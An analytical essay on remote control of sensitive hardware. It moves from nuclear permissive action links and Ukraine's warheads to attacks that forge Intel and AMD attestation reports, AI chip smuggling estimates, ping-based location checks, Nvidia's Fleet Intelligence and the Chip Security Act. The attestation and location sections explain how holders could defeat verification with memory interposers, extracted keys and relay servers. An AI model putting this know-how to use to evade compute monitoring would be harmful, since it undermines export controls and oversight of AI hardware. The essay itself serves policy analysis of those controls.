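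A 1987 study that Bellovin quotes reported the belief that even someone with the design drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a weapon fitted with a permissive action link without the code. An American admiral told Congress more cautiously in 1976 that the links reduced the probability of unauthorised use. Outsiders cannot judge which claim was more accurate, because the designs are secret and no state is known to have tried to defeat a link. A ruined weapon still contains its plutonium or uranium, which a state with its own bomb designers could perhaps reuse.

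### Whom the locks were meant to stop

Historians of the links disagree about how much the host countries worried Washington. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson writes that the government told Congress the policy would protect the weapons from foreigners but worried mainly about a rogue American officer. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) traces the order to concern about the host countries and about Soviet-bloc forces overrunning the bases.

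Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes in the memorandum behind the order: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner wrote that each purpose was technically harder than the one before, so although the deranged individual comes first, as Anderson says, its position is weak evidence that it worried him most. He also wrote that a lock could not fully protect a seized weapon unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

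The United States had reason to fear its hosts. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American missiles in Turkey had no links yet, and the American commander there had orders to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The American defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had no links and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. It took two more years to finish fitting the links, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

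Even in official policy, locks were only one layer of protection. The Department of Defense requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and it uses fences, sensors and barriers to slow an intruder until armed guards arrive. If the intruder gets through anyway, the guards are to "take any and all actions necessary" to regain the weapon at once. The lock therefore needs to hold until American forces recover or destroy the weapon.

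*U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) describes the American units guarding nuclear weapons at allied bases around 1994 as having too many inexperienced officers and enlisted personnel, and mostly commanders who had never held a command at that level. The surest protection was to bring the weapons home, as the United States did from Greece in 2001.

### Warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, most of them on 176 long-range missiles and the rest for a few dozen heavy bombers. Only Russia and the United States had more. Russia had also moved several thousand smaller tactical weapons out of Ukraine by May 1992.

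Ukraine held the strategic nuclear weapons, and in July 1993 its parliament declared that Ukraine owned them, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Leonid Kravchuk, then Ukraine's president, later told the German broadcaster DW that the control systems were in Russia and that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had the suitcase with the launch button. Ukraine could refuse to hand over the weapons but could not fire them without Russia's consent.

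It is uncertain how good the locks were. According to the history on the Columbia University site, the United States offered the Soviet Union its lock technology in 1971, but the Soviets weren't interested. They relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". A former Soviet general implies that they had some technical controls at one point. By the time Ukraine became independent, its missiles needed codes from the General Staff in Moscow. But the system depended heavily on loyal officers, so it was weaker once many of the officers in Ukraine served a different state.

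The most common estimate is that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control. Estimates for the bombers' cruise missiles tended to be shorter, because the planes, crews and weapons were all at Ukrainian bases. Others doubted that Ukraine could afford to gain full control at all. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different tasks: getting past the codes, aiming the missiles at new targets, or keeping an arsenal in working order for decades. Ukraine had factories that built long-range missiles and engineers who had designed guidance systems, so getting past the codes may have been the easiest of the three. The estimates were never tested, because Ukraine never openly tried to gain control.

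Upkeep was a bigger obstacle. Warheads need regular servicing, and some of their components decay. Russia made and serviced the warheads, and Ukraine had no industry that could replace them. Kravchuk told DW that making and maintaining warheads would have cost $65 billion, and that the state had no money. Prices in Ukraine rose more than a hundredfold in 1993. Ukraine also bought the fuel for its nuclear power stations from Russia, which could have stopped supplying it.

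In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that all the warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors as compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would pay at least $175 million towards dismantling. Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debts as payment for the tactical weapons it had already taken. In December 1994, in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left in June 1996.

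### What the warheads were worth without the codes

Many officials and scholars have argued that Ukraine gave up nothing it could have used. They say it could not fire the weapons or afford to maintain them, and would have risked isolation or a Russian attack while it tried to take control. The missiles were built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. On this view, Ukraine exchanged a dangerous liability for fuel, money and international recognition.

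In 1993, during the bargaining, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion in 2022 have made that argument popular again. They show that the promises made in Budapest were weak, but not that Ukraine could have got through the months when it had a nuclear programme and no working deterrent.

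The terms of the settlement are the best evidence that the warheads had some value. The United States and Russia paid because Ukraine might have gained control of the weapons in a year or two, because no one could remove them without its consent, and because the uranium inside was valuable with or without the codes. But if Kravchuk had been able to launch on the day of independence, the negotiations would have been more frightening and Ukraine's price presumably higher. The locks gave Moscow and Washington about two years to negotiate in relative safety, which was longer than most estimates of how long the locks would have held.

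### What carries over to other equipment

A lock on equipment abroad is most useful when its controller can take other action while the lock holds. American guards could call for reinforcements, and diplomats could negotiate with Kyiv. Nobody was going to recover the harvesters that were stolen in Melitopol, locked remotely and taken to Chechnya, so the lock had to hold for the machines' whole useful life, or at least for as many harvests as the controller wanted to deny the holders. The same would be true of a lock on an AI chip in a data centre that no inspector can enter.

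The principle of ruining a device when someone tampers with it could also carry over to AI chips. In 1962 the government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the links. Anderson counts about 7,000 weapons in NATO commands, so the request comes to about $3,300 a weapon, or perhaps $35,000 in today's money. That is about the price of one advanced AI chip, excluding the cost of guards. Mass production would lower the cost, but a protective skin that occasionally destroys a chip by mistake is a bigger nuisance in a data centre with a hundred thousand chips than on a warhead, which goes back to the factory.

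Other differences make nuclear weapons a poor guide to commercial hardware. An attacker can buy spare chips and break them one by one until an attack works, which would be difficult with warheads. A chip also has to run all day for the person its lock is meant to restrain, who can measure its power use and data traffic, whereas a warhead stays off for its entire life. However, a state with a stolen bomb might put a national weapons laboratory to work on it, which few holders of commercial equipment would do.

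The airliners are closer to the machines that private companies export. There were enough of them for a holder to strip some to repair others, and the holder's government treated keeping them as a national necessity. Cutting off parts for more than four years has not stopped the planes from flying. The lessors had one advantage that the owner of a smuggled chip lacks, because airlines want to fly abroad but a disputed plane is safer at home. A chip never has to leave the building for its holder to sell computing to customers anywhere.

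## Laboratory attacks on remote attestation

An AI chip stays indoors, so a distant party can learn about it only through a network that the holder controls, whereas a lessor could learn something about its airliner whenever the plane landed abroad. Remote attestation is meant to make that information trustworthy by having the chip sign a statement about itself with a secret that even its holder should not be able to extract. In October 2025, American researchers forged such statements for servers with Intel processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also broke protections made by AMD. Neither company disputed the result, but both replied that their products do not promise security against people with physical access to the machine, which a holder always has.

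### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep data and code secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a customer rents on somebody else's server.

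A customer far away cannot see whether this protection is switched on, so the chip has to supply evidence. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's processors do it:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret that stays in it for life. The chip derives a signing key from that secret and from the version numbers of its firmware. No two chips have the same key, and a firmware update changes it.
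2. When a virtual machine starts, a small separate processor inside the chip computes a fingerprint of the data loaded into it. Changing one byte changes the fingerprint.
3. On request, the separate processor issues an attestation report of about a kilobyte. It contains the fingerprint, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the software in the virtual machine can choose. The chip's key signs all of it.
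4. The distant party fetches AMD's certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key that covers a family of processors, and the family key vouches for the individual chip's key.
5. The distant party checks the certificates and the signature, then compares the contents with what it expected. If it sent a random number beforehand, that number should come back in the 64 bytes, which shows that the report is new.

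The comparison in the last step works only if the distant party knows which fingerprint to expect. If the software is open source, it can compute the fingerprint itself. With closed software it has to rely on the developer for the fingerprint, and Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that it then learns only that something with this fingerprint is running. A government that wanted to know what a foreign data centre was doing with its chips would therefore need to see the software in advance, or rely on someone who had. Imamura proposes auditing closed software inside another trusted execution environment, which would keep the code secret but leave the audit exposed to any weakness in that environment.

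### What a valid report leaves open

If nobody has stolen any keys, a valid report proves that a genuine chip with particular firmware started a virtual machine from particular data. It does not prove that the software is free of bugs, or that nobody has broken into it since it started. It also does not guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running, since the host can pause it or switch it off.

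An attestation report also does not include the chip's location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) call this a gap between what attestation certifies and what users need to check in *Proof of Cloud*. The identifier shows which chip signed the report, but the maker's certificate does not show who has the chip now. Flashbots, a company that runs services on such hardware, writes in *Mind the Gap* that the attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud company's data centre or in a garage.

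An ordinary cloud customer can accept that, because it knows which company it is paying and can sue. But Asad and colleagues explain that even there, SEV-SNP treats the company as an adversary when it operates the server's software, yet trusts it not to attach probes to the running hardware.

### TEE.fail and its two predecessors

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone with physical access to a server. The team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, built an interposer, a circuit that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server and lets the attacker record the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the team used this repetition to recover secret keys.

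The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but the holder of a server normally has them. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment needed at around $170,000, and some operators had cited the expense as a reason not to worry. The team spent under $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, which presumably excludes the research and building the equipment.

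The damage differed by maker. Intel's attestation reports depend on a key that Intel certifies for each machine, and the researchers extracted one from a server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report on any computer, even with no protection running. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

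Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a recent AMD feature that hides even the encrypted data from the host's software. They do not describe forging AMD's own attestation reports, probably because AMD's signing key stays in a separate processor, whereas Intel's passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe it.

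The researchers undermined Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking Nvidia's chips, by forging an Intel report for the protected virtual machine it relies on, which runs on the server's main processor. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model without any protection while the checks succeeded. Extracting a key from the AI chip would require a different attack, because the memory of a chip like the H100 sits in the same package as its processor, with no slot for an interposer. A holder using the method shown would still need at least one real Nvidia chip to produce the attestation, but that attestation could be used for work running elsewhere.

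Two other attacks had come out about four weeks earlier. WireTap, by researchers from the same universities, forged reports from Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to the Ritual engineer, the attack took under 45 minutes and under $1,000 of equipment. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets. Battering RAM, by a separate group, also used an interposer on DDR4. It redirected memory accesses instead of only recording them, and extracted secrets from protected memory.

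Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes both earlier attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4. The new attack worked on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* adds that the team has made its interposer schematics available, so other attackers can start from a working design.

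### Why the makers' exclusion is decisive

Intel responded that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

This line is defensible for most customers, who rent servers in guarded buildings and worry about hackers or about administrators copying data remotely. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm that the design should not promise protection against physical tampering. The security technologist Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to counter. The protection Intel describes covers customers who fear only intruders and remote staff,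 but not those who fear the cloud company itself, because the company has physical access to the servers.

Schneier's objection is much stronger when the holder is the adversary. The holder of a smuggled server chooses the building and employs the guards, so nobody will interrupt the work, and a ruined memory module costs little to replace. The makers' exclusion covers every case in which a government wants to check on chips in hostile hands. The designers of American nuclear locks, by contrast, assumed that someone hostile might have the weapon on a workbench, and they arranged for it to ruin itself.

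Attestation still has some value against a hostile holder, because a small reseller may lack the skill to forge a report, and a company with other business to protect may not dare to. But an extra $1,000 would be a trivial expense for a holder willing to pay for AI servers.

### New attacks and the wait for better chips

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker may not need to touch the hardware. They used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, by combining flaws in the firmware and circuits around the separate processor that guards the secret.

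A root secret is more useful to an attacker than a single signing key because, as Asad and colleagues note, whoever has it can forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chip. A patch has closed the flaw that the attack began with, but no patch can replace a secret fixed at manufacture, so an attacker who has the secret could still forge a report showing that the chip is patched. A cautious verifier would have to reject all Milan chips, or accept only those it had some other reason to trust. Milan chips are several years old, and the result does not show that newer chips have the same flaws or that they are free of others.

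Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, which the interposer attacks exploit. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption, which encrypted the same data differently each time it was written. Intel gave this up to extend coverage from 512 megabytes of memory to as much as a terabyte in the server version. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

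AMD has made narrower changes. After an earlier attack that used tampered memory modules, its firmware began checking for that kind of tampering at start-up and recording the result in the attestation report. Shen and Qin mention that a cheap DDR4 interposer has already got past such start-up checks. The Ritual engineer describes longer-term research into chips that store no key but regenerate it from tiny irregularities in their silicon. Probing tends to destroy these irregularities, which makes this the closest thing in commercial research to the self-ruining warhead. One of the research programmes will take four years.

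### Tying a report to a trusted building

No fix is in sight, so the available workarounds add a claim about who has the machine. Intel's certificate ties each key to one chip, so a report signed with a stolen key still carries the identifier of the chip the key came from. A remote party can therefore keep a list of chips it believes are held by trustworthy people and reject reports from all others, even if their signatures are valid.

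The schemes differ mainly in who keeps the list. According to Flashbots, Google now runs a public registry where anyone can check whether an Intel-based host belongs to Google. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, any organisation can sign certificates for the chips it manages, and the remote party checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report. This check takes a few milliseconds and works for Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel has released a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

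The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, maintains a shared database of chips and their locations, and adds new entries only by majority vote. Its specification includes automatic checks, but when the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, only the most basic level was in operation, in which people verify the hardware in person, and this is hard to do for thousands of chips.

Rezabek and colleagues, whose paper is also called Proof of Cloud, go further by linking the processor's report to a second security chip in the same server, one that the cloud provider has certified. This prevents a machine in a garage from using answers produced by a machine in the data centre. They acknowledge that the design relies on the data centre acting as a neutral third party. They argue that it will do so because it would lose more in reputation by attacking its own customers than it could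 gain.

All these schemes therefore restore trust only if someone trustworthy holds the machines. TEE Anchor's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. Flashbots describes two ways this could fail. A thief who steals a listed server and restarts it without a reset can keep producing valid "cloud" attestations until the owner removes it from the list. A dishonest operator could also secretly sell listed servers.

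A dishonest operator is the more likely problem with exported chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the people responsible for the servers set out dummies to deceive inspectors. A chip registry would have helped a little, because a dummy with only a serial-number sticker cannot produce a signature. But a dummy with a network connection could perhaps have forwarded the inspector's request to the real server in China and returned a genuine signature.

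In practice these lists work like the whitelist SpaceX and Ukraine drew up for Starlink terminals, where any unregistered terminal lost service. They help the controller decide which machines should receive something, but are much less useful for learning about a machine in unfriendly hands, because no organisation the controller trusts is there to vouch for it. If the controller knew the address of a building in unfriendly hands, it could reject every chip there without attestation.

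Blockchain networks that had let strangers join on the strength of an attestation report reached much the same conclusion. WireTap advised against admitting arbitrary participants. The Ritual engineer found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had other controls on who could run a machine or added them afterwards. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet service was one of the TEE.fail targets, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its production system did not allow the physical access they needed. That is a fair defence, but it means the real protection was control over who held the machines.

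### Hosting by a neutral party

Imamura argues that, after TEE.fail, nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the server, so a neutral third party should run it. He considers a software developer and a customer who distrust each other. A developer hosting the machine could forge certificates, and a customer hosting it could steal the developer's code. He suggests cloud companies as hosts because they keep strangers out and often do not disclose where their data centres are.

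This works well between two companies, but two governments would find it much harder to agree on a host, since the largest cloud companies are American. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government can demand records from a provider under a gag order, and issued over 11,000 such demands in 2023. The essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell. If they do, a government that could compel both the chipmaker and the cloud company could defeat the protection without opening a server. There is no public evidence of this, but a Chinese customer could refuse the arrangement on suspicion alone.

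If both sides accepted a host, the controller would hardly need attestation to stop the machine, because the host could switch it off. The customer would be like anyone else who rents computing time, and attestation would mainly protect the customer's data from the host's software and remote staff.

### From one server to thousands

The researchers attacked a handful of machines, but their results allow a rough estimate of the cost of attacking a whole data centre. The equipment is reusable, so the main cost is labour. At 15 minutes per server, one person would need 250 hours, or about six working weeks, to attack a thousand servers. This excludes shutting each server down, fitting the equipment and dealing with failures, any of which could take longer than the attack. The TEE.fail equipment could also observe only one of at least sixteen memory channels, and the team first had to work out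 how that generation of Intel processor distributes its data. A different model of server might need new research.

The number of servers the holder has to attack depends on how carefully the distant party checks reports. If it accepts any report with a valid signature, one stolen Intel key is enough for a warehouse full of machines. If it records identifiers and notices when the same chip appears in two places, the holder needs a key from every processor. Keeping such records takes almost no resources and could multiply the holder's work a thousandfold, though it would not stop a holder willing to do that work.

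An attack might also go unnoticed. The Ritual engineer considers an interposer attack inside a large cloud company's data centre hard to hide, because somebody has to get past guards, work on a live server and leave, and colleagues may talk. These obstacles would stop an intruder or a corrupt employee, but not a holder who controls the building. From a distance, a server taken offline for an attack would look much like one taken offline for repair, and a holder who attacked the servers before first connecting them would leave no record of downtime.

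Laboratory studies don't measure how often an inexperienced team would fail on unfamiliar servers, or how suspicious a run of outages would look. These unknowns matter less for attacks like the one on Milan, which need no equipment in the server. A holder with a working attack of this kind could probably run it on ten thousand machines for little more than it would cost to run it on ten.

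## What has been observed of AI chips already abroad

Holders of smuggled AI chips have so far had little reason to forge attestation reports, because hardly anyone was requesting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Nvidia and the US Congress have since put more effort into locating exported chips, but neither has adopted any means of disabling a chip found in the wrong country.

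### Counting smuggled chips

The smuggled chips belong to several generations, so the research group Epoch AI also converts them into the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. By that measure, the total is about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Because nobody can count the chips directly, the group combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

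The first estimate adds up the public allegations in indictments and investigative journalism, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that. In the first, American prosecutors allege that people linked to Super Micro, the server maker in the dummy-server case, diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the chips got there. The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000 and doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so are.

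Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), says the known schemes set a minimum for the volume of smuggling. Epoch AI calls its total of allegations "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have tested few of them and some chips may never have reached China. That caution seems right, since Megaspeed alone accounts for more than a third of the total and the evidence in that case is an inventory discrepancy. A strict floor would count only shipments that prosecutors say reached China, and would be much lower.

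Any estimate of the total must also allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI uses roughly this range, with 25% in the middle. The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other number, and Epoch AI's choice rests partly on studies of other crimes, which found that investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud.

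The second estimate starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal, so brokers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales. For example, about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges for 2024, would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives around 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the first estimate.

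CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000, but Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales largely from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

Few people still dispute that large-scale smuggling happens. Nvidia used to dismiss reports of it as "tall tales", according to the think tank FDD (2026), but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech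 Smuggling Network* (2025). Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Inspections have not been much of an obstacle to smuggling. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

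### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of a message's round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. A chip that replies over fibre after 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delay. Radio waves travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a holder with a private radio link could reply faster than fibre allows. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 1,500 km for a reply that took 10 milliseconds.

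A holder can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away, and a smuggler wants it to seem nearer. That would require sending the signal faster than light or signing the random number before receiving it. A quick reply can therefore "rule out that the chip is further away", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts it, while a slow reply gives very little information about where the chip is.

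Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought chips and the trusted server is in Singapore. Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in China, but one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection.

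Timing would also expose a dummy server that forwards an inspector's request to the real one in China, because the genuine signature would arrive too late.

The precision of timing-based location checks depends on having a trusted server nearby. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a third of a millisecond. That is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the margin of error would matter in Hanoi, about 150 km from the Chinese border. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a policy institute, concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and that the network of servers would cost less than $1 million to set up.

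This assumes that the signature comes from the chip. If the holder has extracted the chip's key, as researchers have done with Intel processors, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign the replies while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The timing would then prove only that a device with the key is near Singapore.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware, which are harder for a thief to copy than a key. The prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce a hundred mistakes. The method would also have to handle chips that change with age.

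An even simpler way to defeat pinging is never to connect the chip to the internet. Chips that train a model together need fast links to each other, but the data centre needs no outside connection once the training data is inside. The verifier then learns only that an expected reply has not come. IAPS recommends combining pings with a central register of chips, which would at least show which ones have not replied, but some of those will be broken, in storage or waiting for installation. If 2% of 100,000 chips are offline for legitimate reasons, investigators will have 2,000 such cases to rule out.

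### What CSET found

In a 2026 study, Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the five kinds of methods available for locating exported chips: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pinging, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

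Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspection and pinging currently meet all four conditions. The others are not secure enough, and some also fail on accuracy or verifiability. A video inspection would fail because the holder controls the camera and can show the inspector a room full of dummy servers. But the men in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived people who visited in person, so a physical inspection works only if the inspector can tell a working server from an empty case.

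The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two qualifying methods would find per dollar. Inspections did not find more per dollar than pinging in any scenario, probably because an inspector has to travel to every site, while the same few servers can ping ten chips or a hundred thousand.

The result holds in all 10 million scenarios, so it does not depend on any one guess about costs or smuggling rates within the ranges the team tried. But it comes from a model, not a trial against smugglers. Feldgoise says that pinging has "serious limitations" that make it less useful, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble would deter. CSET recommends physical inspection as a supplement, mainly to follow up on suspicious results. Transformer describes the agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security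 (BIS), as extremely short of resources. If the system produced more leads than BIS could investigate, it would add little to enforcement.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the system in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips across several data centres, and did not originally present it as a measure against smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free and available as an open-source project. It shows customers where their chips are, monitors the chips' health, and uses cryptography to check for tampering.

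According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system judges whether a chip is at its authorised site using data that servers report about themselves and the delay in their communications. It therefore seems to include some form of pinging. How much the delay reveals depends on how close the trusted servers are and on whether the chip itself or the customer's software signs the reply.

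On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed audits by BIS. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin, according to Voltgrid News.

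Neoclouds are a sensible place to start, because Megaspeed is one. If all of its chips had been running the tool, Nvidia might have noticed the gap of 50,000 without sending people to count servers. The requirement should also be hard for front companies to meet. Prosecutors say the front company in the Super Micro case had nowhere to put as many servers as it was ordering, so it could not have shown them all running at an approved address.

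The holder can switch off Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presents it as a monitoring service, so a chip without it should keep computing as before, without anyone having to unlock it. Nvidia would see the chip disappear from the records, and could ask questions, send someone to look, refuse the customer's next order or inform BIS. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

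These consequences matter to the holder only if the holder wants something more from Nvidia. An executive at one American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval to buy. Such a company will leave it running. A buyer in Shenzhen who paid a broker in cash never had an account with Nvidia and has no approval to lose.

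Fleet Intelligence may therefore catch a neocloud that secretly sells some of its chips, when those chips stop reporting. It would be less useful for tracking them afterwards, because anyone who buys a smuggled AI chip after the publicity of 2026 has had plenty of warning about tracking, unlike the people who let the harvesters from Melitopol report their position on the way to Chechnya.

### The Chip Security Act

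The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. In early December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

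Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department can choose from several kinds of mechanism, including pings and "periodic" audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

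Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes the good point that a holder who knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace equipment beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at short notice. Inventory monitoring has a similar problem. Faisal describes the bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but in the most thorough public comparison, CSET judged inventory software insufficiently secure. The department could therefore comply with the law by using a method that CSET rejected.

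Supporters and opponents have argued mostly about whether tracking is feasible and whether it would weaken the chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though using the tool on 100,000 chips held by cooperative customers does not prove that it works on chips held by uncooperative ones.

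Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made a different objection in 2025. Pinging a chip in Singapore cannot show whether it is running services for an American company or is part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, because its location would be the same in both cases. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats location checks as one imperfect layer of enforcement, which chipmakers could add by firmware update without a redesign. Chips already in China would get the checks only if their holders chose to install the update.

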